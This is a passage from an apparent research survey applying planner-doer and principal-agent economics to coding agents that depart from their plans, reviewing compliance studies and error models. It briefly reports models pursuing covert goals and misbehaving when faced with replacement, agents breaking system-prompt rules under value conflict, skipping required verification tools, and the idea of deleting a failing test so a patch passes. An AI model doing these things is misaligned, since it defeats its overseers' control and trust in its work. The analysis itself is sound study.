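A doer with a given θ makes the same choice as an economic planner with a shock of θ/β. The economic planner would therefore make the doer's choice in some circumstances, unless θ/β exceeds the highest possible shock. Above that point no shock could justify the choice, so flexibility has no value. The minimum starts to bind at a slightly lower θ, the θ_p for which θ_p/β equals the average of all shocks above θ_p.

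If θ is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5, then θ_p = 1.5β/(2 − β). When β is 0.9, the minimum binds for 27% of shocks. When β is 0.8, it binds for half of them, and when β is 0.5 or less, it always binds, so the person has no choice left.

A simple minimum is best exactly when (1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ) never falls as θ rises towards θ_p, where f is the density of θ and F its cumulative distribution. This rules out densities that drop too steeply. When temptation is weak, almost every distribution meets the condition. When the condition fails, the economic planner can do better with a more complicated rule, such as one that also bans a band of intermediate choices.

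Amador and colleagues also claimed that the best policy for every bounded distribution includes some minimum, and that people held to that minimum never have to waste money. They claimed that nobody has to waste money if θ has only two possible values. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of Amador and colleagues' propositions. They showed that the best policy with two values can include "money burning", in which a person must throw away some income to choose a particular option, and that money burning can apply to the highest shock even when θ varies continuously. They did not correct the result for distributions that meet the condition.

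An agent's equivalent of minimum savings is a reserve of steps. A scaffold might hold back 15 of 50 steps for testing the patch and let the executor allocate the other 35. This restricts the executor much less than a script that fixes the order of every step.

Amador and colleagues extend their results to several periods only if each period's shock is independent of the last. An executor's shocks may not be independent, because a repository that it finds in a mess at step 3 will probably still be in a mess at step 10. Halac and Yared study persistent shocks of this kind for governments tempted to overspend.

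### The brain as an organisation

*The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) models two brain systems that may differ in their information, in how far ahead they look, and in "incentive salience", roughly how strongly a reward pulls on one of them. Slides on an early version (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) describe a person who works and consumes in two periods. In period t, the doer's utility is θ_t u(c_t) − n_t, where c_t is consumption, n_t is labour, and θ_t is a valuation that only the doer knows. The economic planner cares about both periods and can impose any rule that does not depend on seeing θ_t.

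If the economic planner could see θ_t, it would make the person work as much as possible in the first period, because savings earn interest. Consumption in that period would rise with θ_1 but would not depend on that period's labour. But the planner cannot see θ_1, so the first doer could always claim to have a strong reason to consume. The 2008 paper's main result is that the planner should let the doer consume more only if it also works more in the same period, because a doer with a weak reason won't find the extra work worthwhile. If the systems differ in information and incentive salience instead, the best rule is a cap on consumption.

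A scaffold could use the same idea by attaching some work to each exception. For instance, an executor might be allowed to skip the reproducing test only if it first ran the whole existing test suite. This separates good reasons for skipping from bad ones only if the executor dislikes extra work, which is not a safe assumption. The model also implies that the last doer needs no restrictions, since it has no later period to neglect. The same would be true of an executor on the final step of a plan.

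According to the 2005 slides, there was no evidence yet for two modelling choices, the hierarchy and the assumption that the short-sighted system has the private information. Software agents do offer evidence for both, since the developer wrote the hierarchy and anyone can check what the executor has read by looking at its context, but evidence is lacking that the planner and executor have conflicting aims.

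Embrey criticises both of these models, and Thaler and Shefrin's, for assuming a large change in disposition between one decision and the next without explaining what causes it. This seems a serious problem for agents whose planner and executor are the same language model. Unless there is some reason for the language model's aims to change between calls, the natural starting assumption is that the executor's bias is zero, in which case the best policy is to leave a well-informed executor alone.

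*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) presents a related model that doesn't require short-sightedness. A coordinator divides limited resources between brain systems, each of which has private information about how much its own task needs. The coordinator does best by capping what each system can take. CloudWeGo's default limit of 20 model calls per step is also a cap, although it may only be a safeguard against endless loops.

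### Orchestrators and sub-agents as principal and agent

Several recent papers apply the economics of delegation to language models. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) treats a supervisor model as the principal and the models that receive its subtasks as agents in the economists' sense. It assumes that these sub-agents have information the supervisor lacks and that their goals may conflict with the supervisor's.

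The first assumption is sound. Rauba and colleagues note that a sub-agent's context contains material the supervisor has not read, that its weights are hard to interpret, and that the supervisor usually doesn't see its reasoning. Some of this information is private only because the planner would use many more tokens if a scaffold sent it everything the executor reads.

Their evidence for the second assumption is much less relevant to ordinary executors. They cite experiments in which models pursued covert goals and simulations in which models behaved badly when faced with replacement. These results are reasons to worry about some deployments, but they provide little evidence about whether an executor fixing a date format prefers a quick patch to a lasting one.

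Rauba and colleagues recommend mechanism design, which means changing the rules or the payments so that self-interested parties do what the principal wants. In their example, the owner of a gold mine cannot see whether a worker is making an effort, and a bonus of $100 for finding gold raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. An executor earns no wages, so only changes to the rules are possible during a run. The closest thing to a bonus is the training reward, which the developer has to set before the run.

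*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) keeps the principal's payments to the agent. The agent is a party that uses a language model to perform a task, and it secretly chooses the model and the number of tokens. The paper derives the best linear contract for the principal. In simulations calibrated on two sets of test questions, MATH and MMLU-Pro, both parties learned strategies consistent with the theory. This seems a good description of a firm that sells AI services and pays for its own tokens. An executor call doesn't pay for its tokens, so it has no comparable reason to economise.

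The case for giving the executor discretion rests on its better information and is strongest when its aims match the planner's, but most of this work is about conflicting aims. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, cites a 2002 result by Dessein that delegation is efficient only when the two parties' preferences are close enough. It also cites Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever has the information. A re-planner has formal authority over the plan, but if it reads only the executor's summaries, the executor may have most of the real authority.

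### What this view predicts

On this view, most departures should occur at steps where the plan is wrong or the planner was guessing. GPT-5 mini, which departs from its plan selectively, may be an example. A researcher could test this view by putting a false assumption, such as a wrong file name, into half of the plans and leaving the other half correct. A well-informed executor should depart at the false step and follow the correct ones, whereas a short-sighted executor should skip laborious steps whether or not the plan is right.

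Departures at the false steps should also raise the success rate. To test this, a researcher would have to run the same bug with the departure permitted and with it blocked. Comparing runs with and without departures isn't enough, because a difficult bug may cause both more departures and more failures. Blocking should lower the success rate most where the plan is bad, and very little where it is good.

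On this view, if the planner reads the relevant files before writing the plan, the executor should depart from it less often at the steps that involve those files. Reading the files would not by itself make a laborious step less tempting to skip, so a short-sighted executor should keep skipping it.

Finally, limits should work better than a fixed script unless the executor's bias is large. One could compare scaffolds that permit only the planned step, permit anything, or reserve some steps for testing. In the worked example, a binding cap helps only if the executor is biased. If reserving steps for testing improves results compared with full freedom, the executor's better information can't be the whole explanation, and the executor is probably also biased or making errors.

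### Whether to believe the executor's reasons

The main objection is that an executor's explanation for a departure may be wrong or made up. An executor that skips the reproducing test might write that the cause is obvious from the error message. Rauba and colleagues point out that agents typically compose their explanations for a decision after making it. A researcher who uses these explanations to classify departures will probably count too many as well informed.

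The executor may also have misread the code. In the delegation example, suppose the executor's estimate of x is off by a random amount with variance s². The expected loss under full discretion is then b² + s². Even with no bias, the executor does worse than the fixed plan if s is above about 0.29.

But this view doesn't depend on the explanations. The log of a run contains what the executor had read before it departed, and tests can determine whether the departure helped. The researcher can also change the information and run the task again, which in the invoice example means deleting the comment about the template. If the executor edits the template just as often without the comment, the comment was not the reason for the departure, whatever the executor wrote.

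Some departures need no explanation because nothing the executor could have learned would justify them. In Amador and colleagues' model, these are the choices of doers whose θ/β is above the highest possible shock. A plausible example for an agent is deleting a valid test because the patch fails it, which a scaffold can simply block.

Other departures are justified only if some fact is true, and the scaffold can often check that fact. Amador and colleagues observe that if an outsider could verify θ, a rule could depend on it and there would be no need to trade commitment against flexibility. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) describes a version of delegation in which the informed party proposes an action and the principal accepts it only if it meets a standard announced beforehand. Similarly, a scaffold could let an executor skip writing a reproducing test if the executor names an existing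 test that fails on the unpatched code. The scaffold can usually check this by running the test with one command.

This works less well for judgements such as "this module is too tangled to patch safely", which no single command can confirm. The executor also chooses which evidence to present and can leave out evidence that supports the plan. For departures like these, a developer's main evidence is how often similar ones turned out well in earlier runs.

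## Third view: departures are errors and habits, with no conflict of aims

On this view, the planner and executor have the same aim, but the executor is unreliable. It may depart from the plan because it lost track of what the plan said, fell into a familiar routine, received poor instructions or could not do what a step required.

The main argument for this view is that it assumes less than the other two. The first needs an executor whose aim covers only the current step, and the second needs one that has information the planner lacked. The third assumes that language models make mistakes, including ones that gain them nothing, which is undisputed.

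Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common words. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, and a wrong total saved no effort. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. These mistakes were steps done badly rather than steps skipped, but they show that execution can fail without temptation or private information.

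### A small chance of error at every step

In the simplest error model, the executor follows each step with probability p, independently of the other steps. It then follows all n steps of a plan with probability p^n. If p is 0.9, that is about 59% for 5 steps, 35% for 10 and 12% for 20. An executor with no conflicting aim can therefore depart from its plan in about 65% of ten-step runs, so a departure rate that high does not by itself show a conflict of aims.

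Sinha and colleagues solve the formula for plan length. The chance of success falls to s at ln(s)/ln(p) steps, so it falls to one half after about 7 steps if p is 0.9 and about 69 if p is 0.99.

The formula assumes that p is constant, that errors are independent and that the executor never corrects itself. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four kinds of synthetic task and found that the geometric curve fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But p was not constant, since average accuracy per step in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Most of the models were small or old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so these accuracy levels are weak evidence about current executors.

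Pooling different tasks can also mislead. Suppose p, the chance that the executor follows a given step, is 1 on half the tasks and 0.8 on the other half. The average of 0.9 predicts that 35% of ten-step plans will be followed to the end, but the actual share is 55%. A researcher should therefore fit the model to one kind of task at a time before testing whether some steps have more departures than the error rate explains.

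### The plan loses influence as the context fills

As files and error messages accumulate after the plan during a run, the plan may have less effect on what the model writes next. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that coding agents complied less with a standing instruction as a session went on. The decline was more closely related to the number of functions the agent had written than to elapsed time or the number of turns. In runs with any omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agent still complied 55% of the time afterwards. This looks more like forgetting than a decision to ignore the instruction.

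Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that three of four models examined closely followed prohibitions less often as the conversation grew, while their compliance with instructions to produce an output stayed near 100%. If plans behave the same way, an agent with a long context should follow "write a failing test" more reliably than "do not edit the source until the test fails", which would lead to the early patch.

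The content of the context seems to matter at least as much as its length. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns and found that accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the record had no errors, but even they got worse when errors were added. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not get worse with errors in the record.

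Experiments on goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal, support the same conclusion. *Technical Report* (2025) filled agents' contexts with examples of meaningless replies and found that more examples produced more drift, which it attributes to pattern-matching rather than distance from the original instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio for profit while messages urged them to favour low emissions. Newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps, but several continued in GPT-4o mini's direction when they took over from it after it had drifted. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept to the goal. One departure may therefore make the next more likely, in which case departures would cluster in a few runs instead of spreading evenly.

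Mittal argues that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline, because shortening the context made performance worse. But the shortened context also left out much of the agent's record of its own work, so the experiment doesn't isolate length. *T1* (2026) reports a similar loss in one training campaign, where 98.3% of attempts to summarise the full history failed and the fallback kept only a short fragment. Agents repeated work they had already finished, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Anyone comparing those runs with a plan would have counted the repeated steps as departures.

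The effect of a long context can also be small. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested models on banking conduct rules and found that a long but harmless customer history raised violations only from 9.6% to 11.1%. Models almost never broke rules about the order of steps, such as checking a customer's identity before disclosing anything. Three of the four set-ups had no violations of these rules in the 144 episodes used for each comparison, and the fourth had five. Forgetting the plan is therefore a weaker explanation for departures when the plan is short and explicit and the model is recent.

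### Training has installed a routine

A model may also have a plan in its context and still do what it learned to do in training. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. One was the puzzle in which breeding rabbits multiply according to the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits were permanently infertile, so their number never changed. A reasoning model, which is trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, reinterpreted the infertility as temporary and still produced the Fibonacci sequence.

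Jang and colleagues also tried to separate misreading a condition from overriding it. On 34 altered competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B noted the new condition in 82% of attempts, compared with 76% for a related model without the extra training. When the models had noted the condition, QwQ-32B answered correctly 49% of the time and the other model 59%. The margins of error are about 7 points either way, so this gap is only suggestive, but a second set of problems showed a similar gap. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) found the same tendency across eight kinds of instruction that run against training conventions, and calls it "cognitive inertia".

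None of these experiments involved an agent with a plan, but they make it plausible that an executor that learned from thousands of examples to read a file and then edit it would still follow that order after restating a plan in which the test comes first.

### The planner's message omits what the executor needs

An executor can also depart because it knows too little. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a company rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval. Experienced staff know how to treat an expense of exactly $250, who the manager is and which system takes the request. The written procedure typically leaves such details out, so an agent has to guess. In *The Harness Is the Model*, agents that had to look rules up broke them in 17.1% of episodes where the search found no relevant section and in 10.3% of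 episodes where it found one. The difference was at the edge of statistical significance.

The best-known evidence on communication between agents comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Working with six expert annotators, they studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 failure modes in three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
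|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | Disobeying the task specification, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Verification | About 24% | Checking the result incorrectly |

Ordinary mistakes could produce every failure in the table, but the labels describe what happened without identifying the cause. An annotator would also mark an executor as disobeying the specification if it skipped a test because it was short-sighted. The taxonomy therefore makes the third view plausible without ruling out the first.

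*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) applies a version of the per-step model to 1,012 runs from the same project's data, using as its unit the brief, a message that hands work from one agent to another. The paper estimates that about one brief in sixteen goes off target, which implies that something goes wrong in 47% of runs with ten briefs. The estimate rests largely on one framework and may be too high, because a run that goes wrong tends to generate more messages.

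A fuller message would not prevent all of these failures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the taxonomy to failed runs of newer agents, including bug-fixing agents that consulted a stronger model. The most common errors were incorrect verification and ignoring the other agent's input, so the agent often received advice but didn't use it.

### The executor cannot perform the step

Suppose the test that reproduces a bug needs a database that the agent's environment lacks. The executor tries three times to start one, then patches the code without running the test. If the log lists only completed steps, this run looks the same as one in which the executor never tried to run the test.

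Unfamiliar tools can have a similar effect. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) compared agents that edited files through an ordinary command line with agents that had to use an unfamiliar editing tool. Even after training, the scaffold could not parse 11.7% of responses from agents using the unfamiliar tool, compared with 0.61% for the command-line agents over their whole training run. An executor will sometimes fail to carry out a step that requires such a tool, even when its aims don't conflict with the planner's.

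Long procedures are difficult in themselves. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave models arithmetic procedures of between 5 and 95 steps. As the procedures got longer, models executed fewer of them exactly and skipped steps more often. The worst-affected model's rate of exact execution fell by 57 percentage points, while two others were fairly stable. *StepBench* (2026) asked models to put shuffled steps back in order, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of exact matches fell from 86.8% with two steps to 33.1% with nine or more. Reordering steps is harder than following a list already in order, and some of the orders counted as wrong may have worked equally well.

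### What this view predicts

If this view is right, longer plans should break more often even if p is constant. If the plan also fades, a given step should fail more often late in a run than early. Departures should be common where the plan contradicts a routine familiar from training, whether that routine is quicker or slower than the plan. Changing only the payoff of the shortcut should not change how often departures occur.

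The last prediction is the most useful, but it is easy to test badly. The obvious way to raise temptation is to make the reproducing test more laborious, which also gives the executor more chances to fail. If each action succeeds with probability 0.95, even an executor that faces no temptation will write a two-action test 90% of the time and a six-action test 74% of the time.

A better experiment would keep the actions the same and vary only the charge for running the tests. The scaffold could charge 2 credits in some runs and 20 in others, and refund them at the end. If the executor has enough credits that it never runs out, the charge makes no difference to the task as a whole. An executor that values credits but considers only the current step should skip the tests more often when the charge is 20. One that skips them out of forgetfulness or habit should do so equally often at both charges.

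Some evidence already counts against the strict form of this prediction. *The Harness Is the Model* cites work by Okamoto and colleagues (2026) in which financial incentives and pressure from managers affected procurement agents more than its own milder pressure did. Executors may therefore respond to payoffs in some settings. But a far-sighted agent might respond to those incentives too, so the response doesn't show that executors neglect the future.

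The test proposed for the second view, putting a wrong file name in the plan, needs a similar precaution. Every executor must depart from a plan that names a nonexistent file, so the plan should name a real file that is the wrong one to edit. A well-informed executor would then switch to the right file, while an error-prone one would depart about as often as from a correct plan.

### Whether a habit amounts to a preference

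A defender of the first view can reply that the distinction between habits and conflicting aims makes no practical difference. If training has left the executor with a habit of choosing quick results, it behaves as though it preferred them, and economists infer preferences from behaviour. Shefrin's version of the planner–doer model counts habits as part of the fast system.

*One Step at a Time* (2026) reports a result that both sides could cite. On a set of tasks modelled on banks' identity checks, a frontier model produced 48% of its correct answers without running any of the prescribed verification tools. It may have skipped the tools because they took effort and it could answer without them. It may also have learned to answer whenever it could, in which case it would have skipped them even if they took no effort.

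The preference and habit accounts differ in what would change the behaviour. A preference responds to the payoffs the executor faces now, whereas a habit reflects the payoffs during training and responds to features of the context that resemble training. Deducting more from the executor's payoff for each check should therefore increase skipping only if the executor has a preference. Presenting the same checks in an unfamiliar format, while keeping the deduction and the number of actions the same, should change the behaviour only if it is a habit.

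A more telling test would make the plan quicker than the habit. Suppose the plan contains a one-line fix to be applied immediately, but training has accustomed the executor to reading the surrounding files and writing tests first. An executor that prefers quick results would follow the plan, while one acting from habit would do the extra work. The rabbit puzzle is such a case, since the altered version had a trivial answer but the model worked through the longer, familiar solution.

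If an executor skipped steps more often when the immediate reward was higher, in both familiar and unfamiliar formats, it would be reasonable to call that a short-sighted preference, even if training had produced it.

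## How often executors depart from plans, and what the departures track

Testing the three views requires measuring departures, which two 2026 studies did in very different ways. Liu and colleagues scored how closely bug-fixing agents followed the phases of a plan that developers had written. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents carried out every step of a plan that the agent's own model had written. Neither study varied how tempting a departure was or what the executor knew, so the results are only indirect evidence about the three views.

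### Two ways to score a run

In Liu and colleagues' study, a program labelled every action with a phase. Searching and reading files counted as navigation, and editing the application's code counted as patching. Writing or running a new test counted as reproduction before the first edit and as validation afterwards. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels. The three sets of labels had a kappa of 0.99, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

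For a plan with m phases, Liu and colleagues calculate three scores:

- Plan phase compliance (PPC) is the number of planned phases that occur at least once, divided by m.
- Plan order compliance (POC) is the largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences come in the planned order, divided by m.
- Plan phase fidelity (PPF) is m divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined, so it falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

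Overall plan compliance is their geometric mean:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

In one of their examples, the agent writes a test before it reads any code. Navigation first occurs at action 5, reproduction at 1, patching at 8 and validation at 10. The longest series in the right order is 1, 8, 10, so POC is 3/4. All four phases occur and no others do, so PC is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.91. The table compares this run with two more of their examples and with two runs scored here from the formulas: the early patch and a run that adds the repository's existing tests.

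| What the agent does | PPC | POC | PPF | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, writes a test, patches, tests again | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does all this and also runs existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Writes a test, then reads, patches, tests again | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Reads, patches, then writes its first test | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Reads, patches and submits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

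The early patch is scored as a skipped reproduction, because any new test after the first edit counts as validation. Skipping a phase lowers two of the three scores, but changing the order lowers only one. The scores also don't measure quality, so a trivial test that passes on the faulty code still counts as reproduction if the agent runs it before the first edit.

Oota and colleagues use an all-or-nothing test. Their program matches each step of the plan to the agent's actions. A run keeps its structure only if every step the program can check has a match, in the planned order. Extra actions don't count against the run. An executor that misses one step in ten therefore fails, although it would lose little on a graded measure.

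Telling whether an agent followed a step is also much harder than recognising a phase. Two people who judged 100 runs on household tasks agreed on only 71% of them (kappa 0.35). The program agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34), but all of these levels of agreement are low. One of the plans begins "look around and identify the location of a pillow", and people could reasonably disagree about whether walking to an armchair satisfies that step.

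### How much of the plan survives

Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model. The agents worked on 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub bugs with tests that check whether a patch works, and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Each agent was tested in eight settings: the standard four-phase plan, no plan, the standard plan with a reminder every five steps, and five altered plans. They ran the standard plan three times to check for chance variation and each other setting once, for ten runs per bug and model and 21,120 runs in total.

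Devstral-small consistently followed the four phases in order, but it often added others, mainly by running existing tests. GPT-5 mini also ran existing tests and usually skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 almost never added a phase (fidelity 0.99), but it frequently skipped planned phases or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. Adding a closing summary to the plan hardly changed the other three models' compliance. With the summary, PC was about 0.9 for Devstral-small, 0.8 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.75 for GPT-5 mini. For comparison, an agent that skips one phase and adds one would score 0.77.

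Oota and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B under three conditions. In the first, the model worked in a ReAct loop with no plan. In the second, it wrote a plan and passed it to the same loop, which could ignore it. In the third, the scaffold took the executor through the plan, so only the second condition can reveal departures. The model chose among four types of plan: a fixed list of steps, a list it would revise as it went, a tree of subgoals and a set of alternative plans.

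There were four benchmarks, and the researchers ran each model on them three times. The share of runs that kept the plan's structure was:

- 22% to 27% on ALFWorld, a text simulation with 134 household tasks
- 28% to 45% on Mind2Web, with 1,341 tasks on websites
- 12% to 25% on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified
- 42% to 68% on WebArena, with 204 web tasks.

These figures come from the paper's main table, which doesn't agree with its text. The abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks, but in the table Gemma kept the structure in only 12% of its SWE-bench runs. For WebArena, the text reports 66–69% and plans averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps, while the table gives 5.1 to 6.7 steps. The table seems the better source because it shows the variation between repeated runs, but the WebArena results deserve less trust than the others.

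### Departures resemble the model's own routine

Liu and colleagues' most informative comparison is with the setting where they removed the plan and simply asked the agent to fix the issue.

| Model | With the standard plan | With no plan | Success without the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | All four phases in order, plus existing tests | Mostly the same four phases, with some additions | Slightly lower |
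| GPT-5 mini | Usually skips reproduction, adds existing tests | Often skips reproduction | Slightly lower |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Skips or reorders some phases | Mostly reads and patches | Much lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Skips or reorders the most | Mostly reads and patches | Lowest, with the largest fall |

A model given a plan still skips most of the phases it skips without one. The third view predicts this if training has installed a routine that the plan only partly overrides. All four models used the same scaffold, so the differences between them must come from the models.

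In the table, the two DeepSeek models complied least with the plan but gained most from it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can guide an agent's reasoning even when the agent doesn't follow it properly. A simpler explanation is that even partial compliance, such as running an occasional test, was an improvement, because without the plan these models often stopped after patching.

The first view can also explain some of this pattern. Apart from Devstral-small, the models tended to skip reproduction, which takes effort early and brings its benefit later. But writing a test that reproduces a bug is also difficult, and it may be less common in training data than reading and editing. An error-prone executor would therefore do worst at the same step that a short-sighted one would be most likely to skip. Liu and colleagues changed the plan without changing the effort or benefit of any step,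 so their data can't separate the two explanations.

Other departures are harder to explain as impatience. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini ran existing tests without being asked, which delays the finish. The DeepSeek models often wrote their reproduction test before reading the code, putting the laborious step first. A preference for using the budget could explain both, but habit is the more natural explanation. Existing tests can also help an agent check a patch, so running them may reflect good judgement.

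Training can also give a model aims that conflict with its instructions without making it short-sighted. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* found that GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 were more likely to break a rule in the system prompt if the rule conflicted with values such as security and privacy. This is evidence against the strict form of the third view, in which the executor has no conflicting aim. It gives the first view little support, because protecting someone's privacy is rarely the quickest way to finish a task.

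Oota and colleagues also compared agents with and without a plan, and found much smaller effects. Adding a plan to the ReAct loop raised the success rate in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other six, never by more than 4.4 percentage points. One reason may be that each model wrote its own plan, which contained little that the model couldn't have worked out along the way.

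*DCAS* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, supports this explanation. Its executor, Qwen3-Coder-30B, resolved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified without a plan. Plans it wrote itself added 5.4 points, and plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 15. The executor must have used the better plans to some extent, though a strong planner may have worked out the fix itself and written it into the plan.

### Longer plans break more often

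Oota and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the simplest error model, in which the executor follows each step with the same probability. Suppose plans of 4–5 steps average 4.5 steps and plans of 6–7 steps average 6.5. If the executor follows a share s of the shorter plans in full, the model predicts that it will follow s^(6.5/4.5) of the longer ones in full.

| Benchmark | Model | 4–5 steps, observed (%) | 6–7 steps, predicted (%) | 6–7 steps, observed (%) |
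|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 36.7 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 36.5 | 23.3 | 9.5 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 4.8 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 39.2 | 25.9 | 31.2 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 31.5 | 18.9 | 17.9 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 24.8 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.6 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 22.3 | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4 | 13.3 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
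| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 68.7 | 58.1 | 64.1 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 59.1 | 46.8 | 39.7 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 53.9 |

The prediction is within about 7 points in ten of the twelve rows, which is surprisingly good for such a crude model. The exceptions are Qwen and Gemma on ALFWorld, whose longer plans broke far more often than predicted.

This agreement is weaker evidence for the third view than it looks, because the model only requires departures to occur at a steady rate, whatever causes them. An executor that correctly judged one step in five to be unnecessary would produce the same curve as one that forgot one step in five. A short-sighted executor would also produce it if tempting steps were spread evenly through its plans.

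Task difficulty and plan type also change between the columns. Longer plans go with harder tasks. On ALFWorld, an expert needs about 4 actions to examine an object under a lamp but almost 9 to find and place two objects. Gemma's step-by-step plans on ALFWorld averaged 4.3 steps, and 49% survived, while its trees of subgoals averaged 10 steps, and fewer than 1% survived. The steep fall in Gemma's survival rate between the two lengths may partly reflect a switch from lists to trees.

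Trees aren't always harder to follow, however. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 29% of its fixed plans, which averaged 4.7 steps, and 14.5% of its trees, which averaged 9.8. The implied probability of keeping to each step is roughly 0.77 for the fixed plans and 0.82 for the trees.

Scoring errors also accumulate as plans get longer. If the matching program missed 5% of the steps an executor had carried out, it would wrongly fail 40% of ten-step plans that the executor had followed perfectly. Some of the decline probably comes from the measure itself, given the low agreement between human judges.

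The survival rate sometimes levels off as plans get longer. Gemma's rate on Mind2Web was 13.4% for plans of 6–7 steps, 12.7% for 8–10 steps and 11.3% for longer plans, whereas a constant error rate would have reduced it to about 6% at nine steps. Pooling easy and hard tasks would produce this leveling.

Liu and colleagues' data are mixed on whether agents pay less attention to the plan as a run goes on. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates across the models, which suggests that they do, although only DeepSeek-V3 complied noticeably more. But compliance did not fall with the size of a run (the correlations were slightly positive, at no more than 0.2), and Devstral-small had by far the longest runs and also the most orderly ones. Attention to the plan could still decline gradually, because a longer run gives an agent more chances to reach every phase at least once, which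 could hide the decline.

### Whether departures do harm

If departures were mostly mistakes, runs that follow the plan more closely should succeed more often. Liu and colleagues found strong evidence of this pattern for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and weaker evidence for DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). They found no reliable difference in compliance between successful and failed runs for DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.60) or GPT-5 mini (p = 0.285), though GPT-5 mini's failed runs complied slightly more.

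These comparisons don't show that following the plan caused the successes, since hard bugs may cause both departures and failures. Early breakdowns can also cause both, because an agent that breaks down after a few actions can't finish the plan or fix the bug.

GPT-5 mini's departures look the most deliberate. On easy bugs, where the bug report often contains enough information to locate the fault, it tended to go straight from reading to patching. On harder bugs, it more often wrote a test to reproduce the problem first. This fits an executor that skips a step it has learned it doesn't need. It also explains why failed runs followed the plan more, since more of them were on hard bugs. When Liu and colleagues removed reproduction from the plan, GPT-5 mini resolved notably fewer bugs, so the test was useful in at least some cases.

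On the first view, an obvious fix is also a more tempting one. But if GPT-5 mini were giving in to temptation, skipping the test on easy bugs should have lowered its success on them. The second view explains the skipping better, but it remains unproven because nobody has compared results on those bugs with the skip permitted and with it blocked.

On the harder SWE-bench Pro, average compliance was 13% lower. The agents gave up early on writing reproduction tests and used existing tests to check their patches, and the DeepSeek models often went back and forth between reading and patching without reaching validation. This is consistent with all three views, since a harder test is more tempting to skip, less likely to be worth the effort, and easier to get wrong. The sample is also small and selective, because Liu and colleagues kept only the 31 of 266 bugs that at least one of their models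 had resolved with the standard plan.

Some bugs were solved only when there was no plan to follow, but most of these cases disappeared on repetition:

| Model | Bugs resolved only without the plan | Remaining after repeated runs | Bugs with the same outcome in all three standard-plan runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 4 | 323 of 497 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 7 | 287 of 497 |
| Devstral-small | 28 | 16 | 308 of 497 |
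| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 4 | 401 of 497 |

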